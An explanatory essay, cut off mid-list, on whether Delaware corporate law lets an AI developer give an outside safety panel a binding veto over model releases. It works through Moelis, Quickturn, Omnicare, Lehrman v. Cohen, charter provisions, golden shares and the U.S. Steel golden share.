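# Can an AI Company Give an Outside Body a Binding Veto Over Safety Decisions? The Limits Set by Delaware Corporate Law

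## Who runs a Delaware company, and what an outside veto would change

A corporation is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. It acts only through people, and corporate law determines who those people are. Each US state writes its own corporate law, and a company can choose which state's law governs it by incorporating there, even if its offices are elsewhere. Most of the largest American companies have chosen Delaware, where the law puts a board of directors in charge.

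That arrangement matters to anyone who thinks a company building powerful AI systems should need an outsider's consent before its riskiest steps, such as releasing a new model. A Delaware company may freely ask outsiders for their opinion, but it is much less clear that it may give them a binding veto, meaning one the company cannot lawfully override.

Over two-thirds of the Fortune 500 have their legal home in Delaware, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*, and the state's share of American initial public offerings is close to 70%. The report, which also promotes the state to businesses, credits a flexible statute, experienced lawyers, a filing office that can process papers in as little as half an hour, and the Court of Chancery, a specialist business court whose rulings are appealed directly to the Delaware Supreme Court. The court matters most to a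 company deciding what its board may promise, because its judges have written most of the modern American case law on corporations and there is usually a precedent to argue from. Some people were uneasy about the state's standing early in 2025, but Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported that the number of registered entities grew by about 130,000 that year and that the secretary of state thought the unease had subsided.

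Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a Delaware company. So is OpenAI Group, the for-profit arm of OpenAI, as the legal scholars Fried and Reiter note in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Both are public benefit corporations. This kind of for-profit company still has a board, but its directors balance stockholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.

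### Five outsiders and a model release

Suppose a Delaware corporation trains large AI models. Its directors worry that commercial pressure will push them into a release they regret, so they set up a panel of five outsiders: a virologist, a computer-security researcher, a former regulator and two specialists in testing AI systems. None is a director, employee or stockholder of the company. The company promises not to release any new model over the panel's objection.

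Two years later a model is ready, and the panel votes four to one to block its release because tests suggest it could help an amateur break into hospital networks. The directors have read the same test results but think the safeguards are good enough. They also know that a competitor is about to launch something similar, and they want to release the model.

The law on outside vetoes matters in practice only when the outside panel and the board disagree. The outcome can then depend on what kind of promise the company made and where it wrote the promise down.

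### The board manages, unless the charter provides otherwise

In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors, the directors choose and oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive and other senior managers hire everybody else. Directors meet a few times a year and do not run the company from day to day, but everyone else's authority comes from theirs. Under the first sentence of Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, the board must either manage the company itself or direct the people who do. The board can therefore delegate to managers. If the chief executive of the invented company normally approves model releases, that is because the board allows it, and the board can take that power back.

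The same sentence says the board manages the company "except as may be otherwise provided" in the corporation statute "or in its certificate of incorporation". The certificate of incorporation, usually called the charter, is the founding document that a company files with the state. If the charter provides otherwise, Section 141(a) assigns the board's "powers and duties", to the extent the charter specifies, to "such person or persons" as the charter names. That wording does not require those persons to be directors or stockholders. But the duties come with the powers, so a panel that took over part of the board's job might also take over part of its legal exposure.

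Delaware judges start from the rule and require a company to invoke the exception properly. Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery collected the Supreme Court's statements of the rule in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024). In one of them, the justices called it a "cardinal precept" that directors, rather than shareholders, manage the company. Even a stockholder who controls most of the votes does not displace the board, and five outsiders with no shares have a weaker claim to do so.

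The company could make the panel part of the board only if the panel stopped being an outside body. Under the Delaware Code, a director must be a natural person, so an outside organisation cannot hold a seat, and a board committee may consist only of directors. The company could have the panel's five members elected as directors and give a committee of those five the board's full authority over release decisions. They would then owe the same duties as any other director, and in most companies the holders of a majority of the voting shares could remove them without giving a reason.

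### Statute, charter, bylaws, contract

The exception in Section 141(a) mentions no company document except the charter, so where a company writes its promise can matter more than the wording. In *Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann* (2015), Laster explained that Delaware law ranks the corporation statute first, then the charter, then the bylaws, which are the company's internal rules. A bylaw that conflicts with the charter or the statute is void, meaning it never has legal effect, and so is a charter provision that conflicts with the statute.

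That case shows how people can get the ranking wrong. The partners in a company that sold latex gloves had signed a joint-venture contract that gave the chairman a tie-breaking vote and said the contract would prevail over the charter wherever the two differed. The bylaws included the tie-breaking vote, but the charter did not. When the board split over a trademark royalty, the chairman broke the tie, and a director on the losing side sued. The statute allows a charter to give some directors more votes than others, but Laster had enough doubt about whether a bylaw could do so that he ordered a prompt trial. Five days after the lawsuit began, the chairman's allies called a meeting to add the clause to the charter.

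Charters rank high partly because they are public and hard to change. The board must first approve an amendment and recommend it to the stockholders, who then vote on it. The software company N-able made a handful of its charter provisions "subject to" a private agreement with two investment firms, and argued that this phrase gave the whole agreement the same rank as the charter. Laster rejected the argument in *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc* (2024), because that would have let the parties to the agreement change the charter among themselves, without the vote that the statute gives the other stockholders. An AI developer should therefore not expect one line in its charter to give a separate safety agreement with its panel the same rank as the charter.

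Ordinary contracts rank below all of this, yet companies use them to limit their own choices every day. A company may promise to buy its chips from only one supplier, or promise a lender that it will pay no dividends until it has repaid its loan. Nobody thinks such promises take management away from the board. A promise to obey a safety panel is similar in form, but whether it is also similar in substance is one of the main points in dispute.

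### What directors owe, and when courts step in

Directors hold their power on behalf of others, and in using it they owe two fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's guide for general readers, explains both.

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. They need not read everything, but they must review the material information critically. A board that approved a release without asking for the safety test results would risk breaching this duty. However, courts generally look for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. A company's charter can also free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care.

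The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation's benefit and not their own. A director would breach it by voting to release a model in order to raise the price of shares they were about to sell. Under the same duty, directors may not break the law for profit and must make a good-faith effort to ensure the company has policies for complying with the regulations that apply to it. No charter can excuse directors from liability for breaching this duty.

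Courts enforce these duties with restraint under the business judgment rule. If most of the directors have no conflicting interest, and the board acted with due care and in good faith, a court will not second-guess the decision, even if it turned out badly. Directors who studied the hospital-network tests, questioned the engineers and released the model would ordinarily keep that protection if an attack followed. Directors who held the model back, believing in good faith that waiting served the company, would have the same defence if stockholders sued over lost sales. A board that wants to follow its panel's advice can therefore already do so, usually with little legal risk, and a binding veto adds something only when the board does not want to follow that advice.

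Delaware courts test corporate acts twice, once for legal power and once for fairness, so an act that complies with the statute and the charter can still fail. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court reviewed bylaws that the drug company AIM ImmunoTech had adopted on the nomination of directors. Most of the bylaws before it passed the legal test because they were consistent with the charter, were not prohibited by law and addressed a proper subject. The court still refused to enforce them because the board's main purpose had been to obstruct a stockholder's nominees. A legally valid safety veto could also fail the fairness test if its real purpose were to keep the current directors in control.

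### From advice to a binding veto

People use the word "veto" loosely for several different arrangements, and the invented panel could have any of them.

If the panel only gives *advice*, it reports that the model is unsafe and the board decides what to do. This is the easy case, because the Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on an outside expert, provided that the expert was chosen with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence.

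A *duty to consult* requires the company to tell the panel about a planned release and hear its objections before acting. The board can go ahead despite the objections, but it breaches the duty if it skips this step. A right to notice alone is weaker. When Anthropic launched its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors, it gave the trust a right to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the business.

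A *veto the board can override* blocks the release unless the directors conclude that their duties require them to proceed. Lawyers call this exception a fiduciary out. In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (2026), for example, Laster approved the settlement of a stockholder's lawsuit over an insurance business. Goosehead's founders and their fellow early owners held consent rights over mergers, new lines of business and much else. The settlement lets the board act without their consent if it reasonably determines that this is "necessary to comply with its fiduciary duties". The board must normally first give the holders notice and a chance to speak at a board meeting. This arrangement is much stronger than advice because, as Laster pointed out, the holders can challenge in court whether the board's determination was reasonable. The directors therefore don't regain the discretion that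 the business judgment rule would otherwise give them.

Under a *binding veto*, the board cannot override the panel. If the panel refuses, the company may not lawfully release the model, even if the directors are sure the panel is wrong. In Moelis, the board of an investment bank had promised to get written approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, before taking eighteen kinds of decision. The bank argued that the board kept its powers because the founder could block its decisions but could not order it to act. Laster disagreed, quoting the legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge: "the power to review is the power to decide." He reasoned that directors may freely follow someone's advice, but that a contract preventing them from acting is different, and matters only when the two sides disagree. His ruling covered all eighteen powers together, which left the board able to do almost nothing alone. A panel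 with a veto over model releases only would hold far less power, although at an AI developer that one decision may matter more than most of the eighteen.

### What the dispute is about

When the hypothetical board decides to release its model over the panel's objection, a court would have to decide whether directors may agree to such a veto at all, since they would be using their judgment once to give up using it later. If they may, the court would also have to decide whether the veto requires a contract with the panel, a bylaw, a charter provision, or a special share carrying a right to refuse. Section 122(18), enacted in 2024, lets a company grant consent rights by contract to its present or prospective stockholders, but the five panellists own no stock.

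The panel might also be right that the company must keep its promise and still be unable to sue, because the rights to elect, remove and sue directors belong to stockholders. Before the veto is ever used, a later board might end the arrangement by cancelling the contract or no longer appointing panellists, and directors and stockholders acting together can amend a charter.

On the first of three competing views, a company cannot give an outside body a binding veto over safety decisions, because the final decision belongs to the directors and they may not promise it away. The reasoning in Moelis is the fullest recent support for this view, at least for promises made outside the charter, but its authority is uncertain. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the outcome in January 2026 because the plaintiff had sued too late, without ruling on whether the founder's rights were valid.

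On another view, a company can give an outside body a binding veto if it uses the right legal instrument, and the Supreme Court's reasoning supports this. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, by Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, explains that the bank could lawfully have put the founder's rights in its charter, so the contract was at worst voidable, meaning that it stood unless somebody challenged it in time. Laster himself had written that the founder could have had most of what he wanted through the charter or a single "golden share".

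The last view is that a company should not give an outside body a binding veto, or that such a veto would not work. Fried and Reiter argue that the people a company appoints to guard its mission may do too little, by giving in to founders and investors, or too much, by harming both the investors and the mission.

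## The case that directors cannot hand over the final decision

The stockholders of the invented AI company can vote out its directors and sue them for disloyalty, but they can do neither to the five panellists. If the panel's refusal binds the company, the panellists make the decision without answering to the stockholders, while the directors remain answerable for it. This objection would apply even if the panellists were careful and unbiased, and had better judgment than the board. Delaware judges have developed it since the 1950s, mostly in disputes over oil, takeovers and boardroom elections.

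### An arbitrator in the boardroom

In 1947 several oil companies and investors founded the American Independent Oil Company to look for oil in the neutral zone between Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. They filled its fifteen board seats roughly in proportion to their shares. Three years later, a group holding a majority of the shares signed a pact to keep control and named its eight directors as its agents. If seven of the eight agreed on a policy, the group's members would do their best to make all eight vote for it. If seven could not agree, the question would go, wherever possible, to an arbitrator with no financial interest in the company. The members also promised to use any legal means to remove a director who did not vote as the agents or arbitrator had decided.

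At a board meeting in Chicago in December 1954, two of the eight broke with the rest of the group and backed a plan to consider new bylaws, one of which would let the board dismiss any officer without cause. The others accused them of violating the pact, and the stockholders who had never signed it asked the Court of Chancery to strike it down. In *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), Chancellor Collins Seitz ruled for those stockholders.

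Seitz reasoned that every director has a duty to vote by his own best judgment, and that the pact could oblige a director to vote against that judgment. The signatories replied that in practice directors vote as their backers wish. Seitz was willing to let stockholders agree on "a course of persuasion", but he would not enforce a contract that took away the directors' own judgment "in a very substantial way". He also objected that the pact might let an outsider dictate what the board did, and that it could let seven of the fifteen directors control the board.

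The arbitrator in that pact closely resembles the safety panel, since he was a disinterested outsider whose ruling would settle a question that otherwise belonged to the directors. Seitz relied partly on the pact's breadth. It covered everything that might come before the board, whereas the AI company's panel rules only on model releases, and the company could argue that this distinguishes its case. But Seitz also thought it enough that a director might feel bound to honour a decision he disagreed with, and a director of the AI company would be in that position whenever the panel refused a release that the director supported.

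After the ruling, the group asked Seitz to uphold the rest of the pact, and he did. The same arbitrator could therefore still decide how the group voted its shares, including in board elections. Stockholders may vote in their own interest and can agree to be bound by an outsider's decision, but directors vote on behalf of the company. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed part of Seitz's decision in 1957 on other grounds, but, as Laster recounted in Moelis, it has repeatedly endorsed his test for directors since.

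### When circumstances change after the promise

Under Delaware law, a contract is "invalid and unenforceable" to the extent that it requires a board to act, or not to act, in a way that limits the exercise of its fiduciary duties. The Delaware Supreme Court set out this rule in *Paramount v. QVC* (1994) and repeated it in *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro* (1998). In 1993 the film and publishing company Paramount had agreed to merge with Viacom and promised not to negotiate with rival bidders except under narrow conditions. The shopping channel QVC then offered more money. Paramount's directors argued that their contract limited how they could respond, but the court rejected that argument.

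A promise never to release a model over the panel's objection is a promise to refrain from acting, so it seems to fall squarely within this rule. But the rule applies only "insofar as" the promise conflicts with the directors' duties. The board will struggle to show that its duties compel it to release a model, because the business judgment rule usually protects directors whether they release it or hold it back. The promise would conflict with those duties in an emergency, for instance if the company would run out of money without the release, or if hospitals needed the new model to defend themselves against attacks already under way.

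Quickturn, a maker of equipment for testing chip designs, lost on a broader ground. In August 1998 its competitor Mentor offered to buy its shares for about 50% more than the market price and announced a campaign to replace its board. Quickturn already had a "poison pill", a device that makes a hostile takeover ruinously expensive unless the directors cancel it. The board then added a rule that barred any newly elected majority of directors from cancelling the pill for six months if doing so would help Mentor. The existing directors, all but one of them independent of management, said they wanted any new directors to learn what the company was worth before selling it.

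The Court of Chancery struck down the rule as a disproportionate response to the bid. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the result because the rule conflicted with Section 141(a), which gives a newly elected board full power to manage the company. Any limit on that power had to appear in the charter, and Quickturn's charter contained none. The rule covered only one subject and lasted six months, but the Supreme Court still found it invalid because that subject, a possible sale of the company, was of "fundamental importance to the shareholders".

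Quickturn makes it harder for the AI company to defend the veto on the ground that it covers only one kind of decision. The company would have to argue that releasing a model matters less to stockholders than selling the company, which is a difficult argument for a business that depends on its new models. Practising lawyers applied Quickturn's lesson in a 2005 legal opinion for the appliance maker Maytag, which Laster quoted in Goosehead. The opinion advised that a contract outside the charter may not substantially limit the directors' freedom on management policy, even in a single respect.

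One difference from Quickturn favours the company. Quickturn's directors had restricted their possible successors, and the court's language is about newly elected boards, whereas the safety veto would at first restrict only the directors who had agreed to it. After the next election, though, it would also restrict directors who had never agreed to it and whom the stockholders might have chosen because they opposed it.

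In *Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare* (2003), the Delaware Supreme Court refused, by three votes to two, to enforce a merger arrangement that left the directors unable to stop the deal. NCS, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had defaulted on its debts. Genesis offered to merge with it but insisted that the deal be certain to go through, so the NCS board promised to put the merger to a stockholder vote even if the directors later turned against it. Two stockholders who together held most of the votes contracted to vote for it, and the board kept no fiduciary out, a clause that would have let it withdraw if its duties to stockholders required. Omnicare then offered more than twice as much, and the directors withdrew their support for the Genesis deal but could no longer stop it. The court reasoned that the directors' duties had continued after they signed, so they should have kept a fiduciary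 out.

The two dissenting justices thought the board had done its job. It had searched for a buyer, found one reliable offer and, to secure it, gave up the freedom to withdraw. An AI company might defend its veto in the same way, since employees, customers or governments may trust its safety promise only if the board cannot go back on it. The majority would answer that the directors must keep a fiduciary out, which would let the board override the veto, so the veto would no longer be binding.

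Having the stockholders adopt the veto, instead of the board, may not make it safer. The Delaware Supreme Court dealt with a similar question in *CA v. AFSCME* (2008). A public employees' union pension fund had proposed that the stockholders of CA, a software company, adopt a bylaw requiring the company to reimburse the reasonable campaign expenses of stockholders who got at least one of their candidates elected to the board. The Securities and Exchange Commission asked the court whether the bylaw was lawful. The court answered that stockholders could adopt bylaws on the subject, but that this one left directors no room to refuse payment when their duties required them to refuse, for example if the campaigners had been pursuing a private grudge. To be lawful, the provision had to either preserve that discretion or be placed in the charter.

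The court insisted on a fiduciary out even though the sums at stake in such a campaign are small compared with the revenue from a major model, and even though the stockholders themselves would have imposed the obligation. A bylaw barring any release without the panel's consent would face the same objection, even if almost every stockholder had voted for it.

### Bricks, bottles and severance pay

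Taken literally, these rulings would make it hard for a company to sign a ten-year lease, because a later board might want to move. The Delaware Supreme Court had addressed that problem in *Grimes v. Donald* (1996). DSC Communications, a telecoms equipment maker, had promised its chief executive, James Donald, that he could leave with a large payment if he judged in good faith that the board had interfered unreasonably with his work. Grimes, a stockholder, argued that the directors had given up control of the company because they would be afraid to supervise Donald.

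The Court of Chancery agreed that a board may not "formally or effectively abdicate" its power to manage, and the Delaware Supreme Court later quoted that line with approval in Quickturn. But the Court of Chancery dismissed the claim, and the justices affirmed, because DSC's directors could still overrule Donald, although doing so might cost the company a great deal of money. The justices pointed out that every business decision rules out others (a board that has chosen to make bricks is less free to make bottles), so a limit on the board's future freedom is not in itself an abdication.

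With Grimes in mind, a company could agree to pay $50 million to a hospital-security fund each time it released a model over the panel's objection. The directors would keep the decision and attach a price to it, much as DSC did. If the price were $50 billion, no board would pay it, and a court could reasonably call that an effective abdication. Under an outright ban, the directors could not release the model at any price.

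Boards may also leave some questions to outsiders. Laster lists *Rosenblatt v. Getty Oil* (1983) among the cases in which a board satisfied Seitz's test. Two oil companies negotiating a merger had disagreed about the value of their oil and gas reserves and left the question to an independent engineering firm. The engineers answered one technical question in one transaction, and the boards still decided whether to merge. Directors could probably let a panel determine whether a model had passed a particular test. But the panel in the example decides whether the company may sell its product.

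None of this fully explains which contractual limits on directors are allowed, because ordinary commercial contracts, such as exclusive supply deals, also forbid a company outright from doing certain things. The investment bank Moelis based its defence in the Court of Chancery on this difficulty.

### Eighteen approvals and a two-step test

By 2013 Ken Moelis had built a bank with annual revenue of more than $400 million, and he wanted to raise money from the public without giving up control. On 15 April 2014, the day before its shares began trading, the company signed a stockholder agreement with him and three entities he controlled. The agreement required his approval for eighteen kinds of decision, including borrowing more than $20 million, appointing or removing senior officers, adopting the annual budget, paying dividends, settling important lawsuits and changing the company's name.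 It also let him select a majority of the directors, limit the board to eleven seats and claim a proportionate share of the seats on every committee. The company had disclosed these terms in its prospectus.

Moelis held 96.8% of the votes just after the share offering. By early 2024 he had 40.4% of the votes and about 6.5% of the equity, but all his approval rights were still in force. A stockholder who had bought shares in November 2014 sued in March 2023, asking the court to declare those rights invalid.

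The company argued that its agreement with Moelis was a contract like any other. It said that all contracts limit a board to some degree, so Section 141(a) must invalidate either all of them or none. Laster compared this to the ancient puzzle about a heap of wheat, in which removing one grain never turns the heap into something else, yet removing grain after grain eventually leaves no heap. He answered that a judge can tell a housecat from a lion, and that people make such distinctions every day.

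He then reviewed the earlier cases and found that they followed two steps, although none of the judges had set them out. The court first asks whether the disputed promise is part of the company's internal governance. If it is an ordinary commercial contract, Section 141(a) does not apply and the inquiry ends. If it is an internal arrangement, the court then asks Seitz's question, whether the promise takes away the directors' own judgment to a substantial degree.

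Several facts persuaded Laster that the Moelis agreement was internal. The only parties were the company, its founder and his affiliates, and the agreement did not arise from a loan, sale or other commercial deal. Most of its promises bound the board rather than the company. It had no end date, and the board could not cancel it. The founder's rights also resembled those that usually come with a special class of stock.

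Some of these facts would help the safety panel. Its members are outsiders, and their contract might look like a consultancy agreement with a fee and a list of tests to review. But they would be deciding whether the company may launch its main product, and if the board cannot dismiss them, the arrangement starts to look like governance. The veto would be easier to defend if it were part of a real commercial bargain, such as an insurer agreeing to cover losses from a model only if the insurer's engineers approve the release.

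On the second step, Laster struck down the eighteen approval rights as a group but expressly left open whether a shorter list might survive. He also struck down the founder's power over the size of the board and the make-up of its committees, along with the requirements that the board recommend his candidates and fill vacancies with them. But he upheld Moelis's right to name candidates and the company's promises to nominate them and make reasonable efforts to get them elected. In his view, a company may agree to nominate an outsider's candidates but may not require its directors to endorse them regardless of who they are.

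A second Chancery ruling in 2024 concerned a founder's approval rights at BRP, an insurance business. After a stockholder sued, the founder promised to consent to any action that all eight independent directors unanimously judged to be in the company's best interests. One dissenting director could still leave the founder's veto in place. But the court noted that the Delaware Supreme Court had distinguished limits on what a board may decide from limits on how it must decide, and it treated the unanimity rule as the second, less objectionable kind. The AI company could copy this by letting its independent directors override the panel with a unanimous vote. That would make a release over the panel's objection difficult, but the board would keep the final decision.

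### Void, voidable and nine years late

Moelis & Company also argued that the stockholder had waited too long to sue. Under a rule called laches, courts can refuse to hear a claim after an unreasonable delay that harms the other side. Laster rejected this defence in a separate decision eleven days before his main ruling. He reasoned that if the founder's rights violated Section 141(a), they were void, and delay does not bar a challenge to a void act.

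Nobody can make a void act valid afterwards, and later acts that depend on it may also be invalid. A company can, however, ratify a voidable act or defend it in court, for example by arguing that the challenger came too late. If the safety panel's veto were void, the directors could ignore it from the first day, whereas a voidable veto would bind the company until somebody successfully challenged it.

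This distinction held up the Goosehead settlement for more than two years. When the parties presented it in February 2024, Laster thought it would be easy to approve, except that if the founders' rights were void, not even a court could validate them. The case was then on hold until the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in Moelis.

It did so on 20 January 2026, in an opinion by Justice Gary Traynor. The justices held that a contract that conflicts with a statute is not automatically void. From general contract law, they borrowed the distinction between bargains so bad that the law will not help anyone who makes them and bargains that merely break a regulation. They also relied on an earlier case in which a company called a meeting on two days' notice although its bylaws required ten. The company could have lawfully done the same things with proper notice, so its actions were voidable rather than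 void.

*Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund* (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026) draws a general test from this. The challenger has to show that the company had no lawful way of reaching the same result, not just that the method it chose was invalid. Because Moelis's rights could have gone into the charter, the defence of delay was available after all.

The defence succeeded. According to Hoggatt and colleagues, the justices found that the stockholder had no good explanation for suing nine years after the company disclosed the agreement, and six years after the comparable time limit for lawsuits had expired. They presumed that the delay had harmed the company. The stockholder argued that the agreement violated the statute again every day, but the justices replied that the company had signed it once and that everything since was a continuing effect of that act. They said more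 than once that they were not deciding whether the founder's rights were valid.

In his Goosehead opinion, Laster welcomed the new test because the old rule had caused serious trouble for companies that discovered technical mistakes in their past decisions. He was less impressed with the justices' reasoning. He called the notice case "a weak foundation for an overarching test", because people can waive their right to proper notice of a meeting, so a defect in notice was always curable. The criticism is fair, since a board that calls a meeting too hastily still makes its own decision, while a board that promises to obey a founder or a panel has agreed to let someone else decide.

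### What survives the reversal

The law firm McGuireWoods reads the Supreme Court's decision as vacating the 2024 ruling on the founder's rights, which means that no later court has to follow it. But the justices did not say that the ruling's reasoning was wrong, so another judge could still adopt its two-step test. Laster built that test from older decisions, including several by the Supreme Court, and the justices did not expressly overrule those.

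The older decisions are nevertheless weaker than they were. In Goosehead, Laster found it "hard to see" how the cases on Section 141(a) remain good law, "at least as written". The judges in those cases often struck down a promise on its wording alone, without waiting to see how it worked in practice. That makes sense if the promise is void, but if it is only voidable, the surrounding facts usually matter, because the company may have ratified the promise or have another defence.

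Laster also considered the possibility that the new test changes little, since Seitz never used the word "void" in his 1956 opinion and promises of this kind may have been voidable all along. *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void* (2026), a practitioner's summary of Goosehead, reports that Laster expects the effects on Section 141(a) to be harder to predict than those on other areas of law. He also thinks the Supreme Court is moving towards treating a company's governance as a bargain that its participants may tailor.

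The modest reading fits Quickturn well. Mentor went to court on the day it announced its bid, and the case was over by the end of the year. Calling the six-month restriction voidable would not have saved it, because Quickturn could not have argued that Mentor sued too late. A stockholder who promptly sues the AI company over a safety veto would be in much the same position as Mentor. Section 122(18) covers only contracts with present or prospective stockholders, so the older cases still bear on the panel's contract.

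The older cases therefore support a narrow claim about promises that a board makes on its own authority, not the broader claim that a board can never accept an outsider's binding refusal. If the AI company's directors gave the panel its veto by contract, with no fiduciary out and no commercial deal behind it, a challenger who sued promptly could rely on QVC, Quickturn and Omnicare, and the company could not point to any Supreme Court decision upholding such a promise. The challenger would probably have the stronger argument. The same cases would be much less useful against a veto in the charter, because the justices said in Quickturn that limits on the board's power belong in the charter.

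## The case that a veto is lawful if it is written into the charter or a special share

In Quickturn, CA and the 2024 Moelis ruling, judges refused to enforce a limit on the board but accepted that a company could put such a limit in its charter. People who think an outside veto can be lawful rely on these rulings to read Section 141(a) as a default, under which the board manages the company unless the charter gives part of the job to someone else. If they are right, the AI company can give its panel a binding veto, and the difficulty is mostly in drafting it.

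The Delaware Supreme Court's 2026 decision in Moelis depends on the same reading, because the justices treated the founder's contract as voidable on the ground that his rights could have gone into the charter. The Delaware General Assembly seems to have understood the law the same way. According to the official synopsis of its *Senate Bill 313* (2024), which created Section 122(18), the Court of Chancery struck down the founder's approval rights because they belonged in the charter. But Ken Moelis was a large stockholder, while the five panellists own no stake in the AI company.

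### A ten-dollar share at Giant Food

The closest Delaware precedent for giving a neutral person real power in a company is *Lehrman v. Cohen*, which the state's Supreme Court decided in 1966. The Cohen and Lehrman families controlled the supermarket company Giant Food. Each family owned half of the voting stock and elected two of the four directors. After the co-founder Samuel Lehrman died in 1949, his children quarrelled over some of his shares. A settlement left his son Jacob with all of the family's voting stock, but the Cohens insisted that the company add a fifth director to break ties.

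The company amended its charter to create a class of stock with a single share, whose holder could elect the fifth director. The share paid no dividends, and if the company closed down, the holder would get back only the $10 paid for it. All the voting stockholders approved the amendment, and the board issued the share to Joseph Danzansky, the company's lawyer. He elected himself, and for fourteen years there were no ties to break. In October 1964, he voted with the Cohens to give himself a fifteen-year contract as an executive, and the board made him president by three votes to two.

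Jacob Lehrman sued, arguing that Delaware did not allow a share with a vote but no real stake in the company, and that the arrangement let the other four directors hand their duties to an arbitrator, as in Abercrombie. The court rejected both arguments. Section 151(a) allows a charter to create stock that has only voting rights. The directors had not handed over their duties, because the stockholders had given the fifth director his powers by amending the charter, as Section 141(a) entitled them to do. Abercrombie did not support his second argument, partly because the oil investors in that case had made their pact outside the charter.

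Delaware's courts had therefore rejected a neutral tiebreaker in a private agreement and accepted one with a similar job in a charter. This is good evidence that the choice of document matters, but weaker evidence that the safety panel's veto would be lawful, because Danzansky broke ties as a director, with a director's duties, and every voting stockholder had agreed to the arrangement. The panel would not sit on the board, and at a company with many investors some would probably vote against it.

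### A decision by "any person or body"

Section 102(b)(1), in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation*, allows a charter to include any provision about how to manage the business, and any limit on the powers of the corporation, its directors or its stockholders, unless the provision is contrary to Delaware law.

The AI company could use this freedom in two ways. Its charter could transfer the decision on releases to the panel, which would then exercise a board power under Section 141(a) and take on the duties that go with it. Or the charter could limit what the company itself may do, by forbidding it to release any model to which the panel has objected. With the second wording, the company's lawyers would argue that the board has not transferred any of its power, because the directors still decide whether to release any model the panel has not blocked. They cannot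 release a blocked model, just as the directors of a company whose charter restricts it to running hospitals cannot open a casino.

Either kind of clause has to refer to decisions that the panel has not yet made. Section 102(d) allows this by letting most charter provisions depend on facts outside the charter, including "a determination or action by any person or body". The charter must set out "clearly and explicitly" how those facts affect the provision.

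An AI company may therefore leave the panel's decision outside the charter, but the charter should state which models the panel reviews, how it votes and what happens if it objects. A charter that only refers to a separate safety agreement would have the same problem as N-able's.

According to the Delaware General Assembly's synopsis of the 2024 bill, a charter can rely on Section 102 to deny the company the power to sign contracts that Section 122(18) would otherwise allow. If so, a charter could presumably also deny the company the power to release certain models.

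A sceptical judge could cite the line that Laster quoted in Moelis, that the power to review is the power to decide, and treat the limit on the board's power as a transfer of that power to the panel. The veto would probably still be lawful, since Section 141(a) lets a charter transfer the board's powers as well as limit them, but the panellists would then owe the duties that come with those powers.

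A charter provision can also do more than a contract, according to *2024 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* by Zeberkiewicz (2024), a lawyer whose firm helped draft the amendments. The charter can let someone other than the board carry out a corporate act directly, whereas under a Section 122(18) contract the company itself still has to act, and the other party has a remedy for breach if it does not.

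### A share with a veto

The company could instead attach the veto to a share. Under Section 151(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends*, a company may issue classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers, and with whatever special rights the charter describes. The AI company could create one "safety share" that pays no dividends, has no vote in board elections, and carries only the right to refuse consent to the release of a new model. In *Moelis*, Laster had pointed to a "golden share" as an alternative.

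A special share may be much quicker to create than an ordinary charter clause. Some charters already authorise "blank-check" preferred stock, which the board can issue in new series on terms it chooses. If the AI company's charter does so, the directors can write the safety share's terms in a resolution and file them with the state. The filing amends the charter without another stockholder vote. However, stockholders would find it easier to challenge a veto that the directors had created alone, especially if the panellists were the directors' friends and the real purpose was to keep control of the company.

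The outside body need not pay much for its share. The board can issue stock for cash, property or "any benefit to the corporation", as long as the company receives at least the share's par value, which can be tiny.

The company should be more careful than Giant Food was about redemption, the right to buy a share back. At Giant Food, four of the five directors could vote at any time to redeem Danzansky's share for $10. If the safety share had a similar term, the directors could wait until the panel objected to a model and then end its veto by buying back the share for a similarly small sum.

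### A director with four votes

Under Section 141(d) of the Delaware Code, a charter can let the holders of one class of stock elect one or more directors, and can give some directors more votes than others. Section 102(b)(4) allows a charter to require more than a simple majority of the board for any decision. Together, these provisions can give one director a veto.

Suppose the AI company has eight directors, and its charter requires two-thirds of the board's votes to release a new model. On that question, seven directors have one vote each and the eighth, elected by the holder of the safety share, has four. There are eleven votes, so a release needs eight. The seven ordinary directors cannot reach eight without the safety director, who needs the support of four of them.

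The objection that the board had given its power away would not apply, because the safety director, who would hold the veto, would sit on the board. But that also means this is not quite an outside veto. Only the holder of the safety share could remove the safety director without giving a reason. The panel could choose the director and later replace them, but under Abercrombie it could not make them promise to vote as the panel decided. Anthropic's Class T stock also works through the choice of directors.

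### The president and the steel mills

In June 2025 the steelmaker U.S. Steel, another Delaware corporation, put an outsider's veto in its charter. Japan's Nippon Steel had offered to buy it in late 2023 for nearly $15 billion, according to Fortune (2025). President Biden blocked the purchase on national-security grounds, and President Trump then allowed it in return for a national security agreement. The agreement provided for a golden share, a single share of "Class G" preferred stock. The law firm Cravath, summarising press reports, said that nobody can sell or transfer the share and that it has no economic value.

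Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*, a hostile commentary, reproduced the charter's list of ten kinds of action that need written consent. Without it, U.S. Steel may not:

- close, sell or idle its Granite City plant in Illinois before June 2027, or its other production sites before June 2035, apart from some temporary stoppages and emergencies;
- reduce or delay its promised investments;
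- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name or move its legal home abroad;
- cut employees' base salaries before June 2030;
- make a large purchase of an American competitor;
- sell steel over any six months at an average price below 85% of a market index.

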